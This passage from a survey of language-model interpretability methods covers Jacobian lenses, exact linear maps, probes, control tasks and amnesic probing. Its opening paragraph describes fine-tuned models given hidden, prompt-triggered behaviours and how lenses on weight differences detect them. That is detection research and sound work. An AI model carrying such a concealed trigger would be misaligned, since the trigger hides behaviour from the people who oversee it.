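The matrix Jₗ can also be applied to the directions a layer adds to the stream, which comes closer to measuring that layer's contribution than reading the whole state does. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this with fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Each version had a hidden behaviour, such as bringing up whales, that only certain prompts triggered. The researchers subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones in the matrices that write to the stream, and found the directions in which the difference writes most strongly.

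They then checked how highly each lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour, such as *whale*. The Jacobian lens gave the word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. However, it rarely improved the ranking that combined all layers, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

A refined Jacobian lens, the J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, did better than the logit lens in all 12 settings. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and gives little or negative weight to clusters with incoherent readings. It also changes how the gradients are calculated, so the improvement may not come from the clusters alone. When Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded activation differences instead of weight differences, both Jacobian lenses gave mixed results.

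The researchers published the scores for the full vocabulary, so one could check whether *dolphin* and *ocean* rose along with *whale*.

### An exact map for one input

Another approach is to give up the average and find a matrix that is exact for a single text. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, writes the final state at the last position as

final state = M₁·e₁ + M₂·e₂ + … + Mₖ·eₖ

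where e₁ to eₖ are the embeddings of the k input tokens and each M is a matrix. To get these matrices, Golden records the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation during a run and treats them as constants. Golden handles the neurons in a similar way. In many recent models, an activation function multiplies its input z by a factor that depends on z, and Golden fixes that factor at its recorded value.

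A similar decomposition of OPT-125M by Oh and Schuler used tangent lines instead, which left constants that belonged to no token. Golden's version leaves no such constants if the model has no bias terms. GPT-2 has bias terms, so its equation would need an extra term. Golden tested Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the sum reproduced the final state with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

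To see how this differs from an ordinary Jacobian, suppose the last layer in the two-coordinate example adds b² to the first coordinate instead of 2b. At b = 1, a small change in b changes the logit by about twice that amount, so the Jacobian is the same as before. Golden's method writes b² as b × b and fixes one factor at 1, so the layer appears to add 1 × b.

| Starting from the state (0, 1) | True value | Ordinary Jacobian | Golden's map |
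|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Change in logit if b rises to 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit if b rises to 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The ordinary Jacobian is accurate for the small change but gives the wrong logit when multiplied by the state. Golden's map gives the right logit but underestimates both changes. The map accounts for the output on one text but doesn't predict how the output would change if the text were different. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), but Golden now states that the map is accurate only at the exact input, not at nearby inputs.

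### Words from the maps

Golden also calculated matrices that map each layer's input to its output. Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, and each pair has a strength. Golden used the unembedding to turn the output directions into tokens.

The main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", after which Qwen 3 14B predicts *only*. By layer 25, the strongest directions gave words such as *largest*, *most*, *first* and *longest*. In layer 33, *only* was at or near the top of the word lists for several directions, while weaker directions gave *coast*, *route* and *beach*, or *span*, *platform* and *deck*. The strongest directions grouped words that fit the grammar, and some weaker ones grouped words by theme.

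Short phrases in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B showed a similar division. After "To see", the strongest direction in both models gave *the*, *a*, *an* and *what*. Golden counted 21 phrases out of 100 where the two models shared common words like these. Common words also took many of the top places in GPT-2's whole feed-forward updates.

These lists don't show the contributions of single layers, because each map covers everything from the input up to the named layer. The unembedding also leaves out what later layers do with a direction, so the early lists may be unintelligible for the same reason as early logit lens readings. In Llama 3.2 3B, the strongest directions began to turn towards those of the last layer at layer 11 of 28, but the word *only* didn't become readable until layer 19.

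The strength of a direction isn't the size of its contribution, either. For an embedding e, one pair of directions contributes

strength × (input direction · e) × output direction

If the embedding is at right angles to the input direction, even the strongest pair adds nothing. Weighting each list by this product would show which groups of words affected the prediction.

### Inserting the Golden Gate Bridge

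Golden then used the maps to steer larger models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The steering phrase was "The Golden Gate", which the models continue with *Bridge*. Golden took the map for this phrase at a middle layer, applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and blended the result with the layer's normal output:

new output = λ × normal output + (1 − λ) × (map · new embeddings)

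Qwen continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. Given a prompt about visiting New York, Gemma produced text about a fictional Broadway show named after the bridge. Llama mentioned the bridge in a sentence about hiking in the Grand Canyon.

Golden sees this as evidence that the maps capture meaning. The three printed examples show that the maps can carry a concept into new text, but the paper calls them pilot results and gives no success rate or comparison with other edits. The test also applies each map to a prompt for which it isn't exact. If one output direction dominates a map, its output points in nearly the same direction for any prompt, so the method would work much like adding a fixed vector.

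## What probes recover that vocabulary readings miss

A lens or one of Golden's maps describes the residual stream in tokens, while a probe can also find information that corresponds to no word, or to a word that ranks too low to notice. Measuring how much a lens misses requires applying both methods to the same activations. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) does this with three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models have 7 to 11 billion parameters, so they serve here only as a comparison for small models.

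### One question about an image

For each query, the researchers showed a model an image and asked whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. The model had to reply in one word. One set of images had 2,400 computer-generated scenes with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. The researchers also made noisy and blurred copies, which often changed the models' answers from *yes* to *no*.

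They then trained probes on three kinds of input, all taken from the position where the model gives its answer:

- the residual stream, at whichever layer gave the best result
- the tuned-lens logits for *yes* and *no* after every layer
- the model's final logits, first for *yes* and *no* only and then for more tokens

The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe in the last column uses two final logits for each layer of the model, so it gets as many numbers as the lens probe. Scores are accuracies, except in the last row.

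| Property (score from guessing) | Residual stream | Lens, *yes* and *no* | Final *yes* and *no* | More final logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of noise (0.33) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Colour of the object asked about (0.12) | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Its shape (0.33) | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Its size (0.50) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Its position in a 3×3 grid (0.11) | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
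| Average error in the number of other objects (2.00) | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.78 | 1.27 |

Probes that read two lens logits per layer instead of the residual stream lose some of the information about the object's colour and much of the information about its position. Probes that read only the final *yes* and *no* logits recover almost nothing about the object, but with 66 to 82 final logits, depending on the model, they recover most of that information.

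The unembedding turns a few thousand numbers into logits for tens of thousands of tokens, so one could normally recover the normalised state from the full list of logits. Vocabulary readings lose information mainly by keeping only a few of those logits. Below a lens's top ten tokens, a property may appear as a small rise in related words or as a pattern across tokens with no obvious connection to it. A probe can learn both kinds of pattern from labelled examples, but a person reading the list would recognise only the rise in related words, which is also the only one of the two that would be a category-level shift.

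The probe may have recovered colour simply by reading the logits of colour words. A probe on the logits of about a dozen spellings of *yes* and *no* scored 0.36, while one on the logits of 30 to 40 tokens scored 0.84. The researchers chose the tokens that reached the highest logits on any query, so the larger set may have included colour words. If it did, a blue sphere may have raised the logit of *blue* even though the model was about to say *yes*. Most of the questions also contained an adjective such as *yellow*, which a probe could pick up from the question instead of the image. But the researchers found that probes on the final logits could still recover properties the question didn't mention, though less accurately.

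Fedzechkina and colleagues describe some results more favourably than their numbers support. They say that probes on the stream reached nearly perfect accuracy for everything except position, but accuracy for two of the four properties of the other objects was only 0.56 to 0.67, against 0.50 from guessing. They also say that the final *yes* and *no* logits reveal the noise with high accuracy, but accuracy for the type of noise was 0.37 to 0.51, not far above the 0.33 from guessing. Noise does affect the answer, but a low logit for *yes* could mean either that the image was noisy or that the object wasn't there, and the two logits can't separate these cases well.

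The second set of images was ordinary photographs. When the question was about something else, such as a bicycle, a probe on Qwen's residual stream predicted whether the photograph contained a person with 0.94 accuracy. A linear probe on the two lens logits per layer scored 0.75, but a small neural network on the same logits scored 0.90, so even the amount that a lens "misses" depends on the probe. Some of the accuracy may come from the question, since a photograph with a surfboard probably has a person in it. Predicting whether a person is present from the object's name alone would show how much.

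The stream was most informative at intermediate layers in all three models, whereas lens logits from a single layer were most informative at the final layer. A researcher using only the lens would therefore locate the information in much later layers than one using only probes.

### Meaning before the middle layers

Probes also differ in the depth at which they are most accurate. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, gave the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B two-word texts such as "An apple" and used a probe at every layer to predict properties that people had listed for the object, such as being edible. Across 300 objects and 20 properties, accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7, fell, and rose again near the end.

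This seems to contradict the claim that meaning belongs to the middle layers. That claim rests partly on Lad and colleagues' probes for word senses and on probes that read sentiment from the last token of a text, both of which did best around the middle. But these tasks require information from several words, while interpreting "an apple" requires hardly any context.

Bogdan's other experiments support this explanation. Probes for a relation between two things, such as whether a tractor is likely to be on a farm or whether a deer would eat a leaf, did best in layers 8 to 12. Probes that had to tell valid analogies (a seed is to a tree as an egg is to a chicken) from versions with some of the words swapped did best in layers 10 to 15. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler and probed only the last word, the peaks moved to deeper layers. The best depth thus depends on how many words the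 model has to combine and how far attention has to carry the result. "Middle layers" fairly describes where probes best recover relations between words and sentiment at the end of a sentence, but not where they best recover the meaning of a single word.

The fall after layer 7 doesn't show that the model discards the meaning of *apple*, because a property becomes harder to find when other information takes up more of the stream, and each probe was trained on about 250 objects in a stream thousands of numbers wide. Bogdan suggests that the final rise comes from preparing the next word. This is plausible because different words tend to follow foods and tools, so a probe could recover *edible* from the emerging prediction. The early peak would then reflect what the word means, and the late rise would reflect what is likely to follow it.

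The pattern also changes with model size. In an 80-layer Llama model with 70 billion parameters, probes for relations and analogies peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and again in layers 25 to 33. Bogdan offers two possible explanations but considers both speculative.

In the two-word experiment, Bogdan tested the probe on objects that weren't in its training data, so it couldn't have memorised their properties. The result for related words is less certain. That experiment used only 60 pairs, each in both orders. If one order was in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe could have memorised the pair.

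### How much a probe can memorise

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure this problem. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, with probes that labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each word a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

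| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally good at the real task, but the large network can memorise random labels nearly as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% score is therefore weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar.

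Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest the first layer scored slightly higher because it makes individual words easier to recognise. This could skew any ranking of layers by accuracy alone when the same words appear in training and testing.

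Later researchers objected to parts of the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) pointed out that *love* must always be a noun or always a verb in a control task, whereas in English it can be either. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a high control score must come from the probe alone. A state that makes words easy to identify will help any probe with the control task.

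Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched in. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. On a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A sentiment probe could similarly rely on a memorised list of positive and negative words, so its control would have to vary the sentiment while keeping the words the same.

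### Removing what the probe found

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. To test whether a model uses that information, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed it and checked whether predictions got worse. The model was BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides.

"Amnesic Probing" trained a linear probe to read a property from BERT's final state, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. It repeated this until the new probe did no better than always choosing the most common label. For comparison, it also deleted the same number of random directions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

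| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could locate phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information from the model didn't harm its predictions at all. They concluded that a good probe result doesn't imply that the model uses the information.

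The conclusion is right, but the example shows less than it seems to. In this test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so phrase boundaries were of little use. With the word hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The boundaries mattered most in the middle layers, so BERT may use this information before the final state, where most of the removals took place.

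Removing part-of-speech information from BERT while the word was hidden clearly changed which categories of word it predicted. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as *the*, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. At 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it. In one case, its prediction changed from *and* to *rotate*. The removed information had evidently made BERT more likely to predict function words as a group. This category is again grammatical, though, and BERT's training task differs from next-token prediction.

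Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the study and found that the original removal method was too destructive. To remove grammatical relations, it deleted 779 directions, although BERT's state is only 768 numbers wide. Word accuracy fell to 9%, but deleting as many random directions lowered it to 5%. Random deletion also lowered accuracy more than targeted deletion for a finer set of parts of speech, but not for the 12-class set.

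Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried mean projection, which removes just one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's average state and the average of the others. This lowered word accuracy to 79% for grammatical relations, 65% for fine parts of speech and 87% for the 12 classes. Random removal now had almost no effect. A third method, LEACE, lowered accuracy less than mean projection but more than random removal. So the original finding that BERT uses grammar holds up, but for the 12 classes the loss is about 7 points with mean projection instead of 32. They didn't have the data to repeat the test on phrase boundaries.

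Removal can also be incomplete. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used separate probes to check whether edited BERT states encoded a singular or plural subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original removal method scored only 0.33 for completeness in the final layer. A related method, which used the same classifiers to switch singular and plural instead of erasing the distinction, scored 1.00 and did only slightly more damage to other information.

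Canby and colleagues think this is because the subject of every English sentence is either singular or plural. A state with grammatical number erased is unlike anything the checking probes were trained on, whereas a state changed to plural resembles one from a real sentence. This favours experiments that replace one value with another, like Tigges and colleagues' patch along the sentiment direction. However, no method was reliable at every layer.

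### When the methods disagree

| Result | Example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe finds it, a lens doesn't | Word senses in the middle layers (Lad and colleagues) | The state contains the information | Whether later layers use it |
| A probe and a lens find it, but removal has no effect | Closest case: *Spanish* in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a Spanish passage | The prediction doesn't depend on the part removed | Whether the model has another copy, or the removal was incomplete |
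| A lens shows it, but later layers overwrite it | *oreceptor* after "an aut" in GPT-2 | The state favoured that token at that depth | Whether it influenced the final prediction |
| Patching changes the output, but a probe finds nothing | Object counts in the middle layers of a vision transformer | Something in the patched state affects the output | What that information is, and in what form |

Information that only the probe recovers can still affect the next-token prediction, because a later layer may turn it into a logit, as in the two-coordinate example.

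The *Spanish* case doesn't fully match the second row, because the experiment used a lens and swapped *Spanish* for *French*, but didn't use a probe or remove the direction. The BERT phrase-boundary case is also incomplete, because nobody tried a lens. Both cases depend on the task. The *Spanish* direction mattered when Sonnet had to name the language, so "without effect" applies only to the predictions tested.

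Fedzechkina and colleagues found another example of overwriting. With very noisy images, the tuned lens often still gave *yes* a high probability in the middle layers, and the last layers then lowered it. The lens reading also switched more often between *yes* and *no* when the images were noisier. An early *yes* could be a real judgement that the model later revised, or just a default for this kind of question. Comparing the same layers on images without the object could help distinguish the two.

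The last row is the hardest to interpret. In BERT with the word hidden, removing part-of-speech information did some of its greatest damage at layer 3, although a probe could read that information accurately only towards the last layers. The information may have an effect before a probe can read it, or the removal, which used the same kind of linear probe, may have deleted directions at layer 3 that merely correlate with parts of speech. Copying a whole state, as Zahedi and colleagues did for opposites and translation, avoids this problem but carries over everything that differs between the two prompts.
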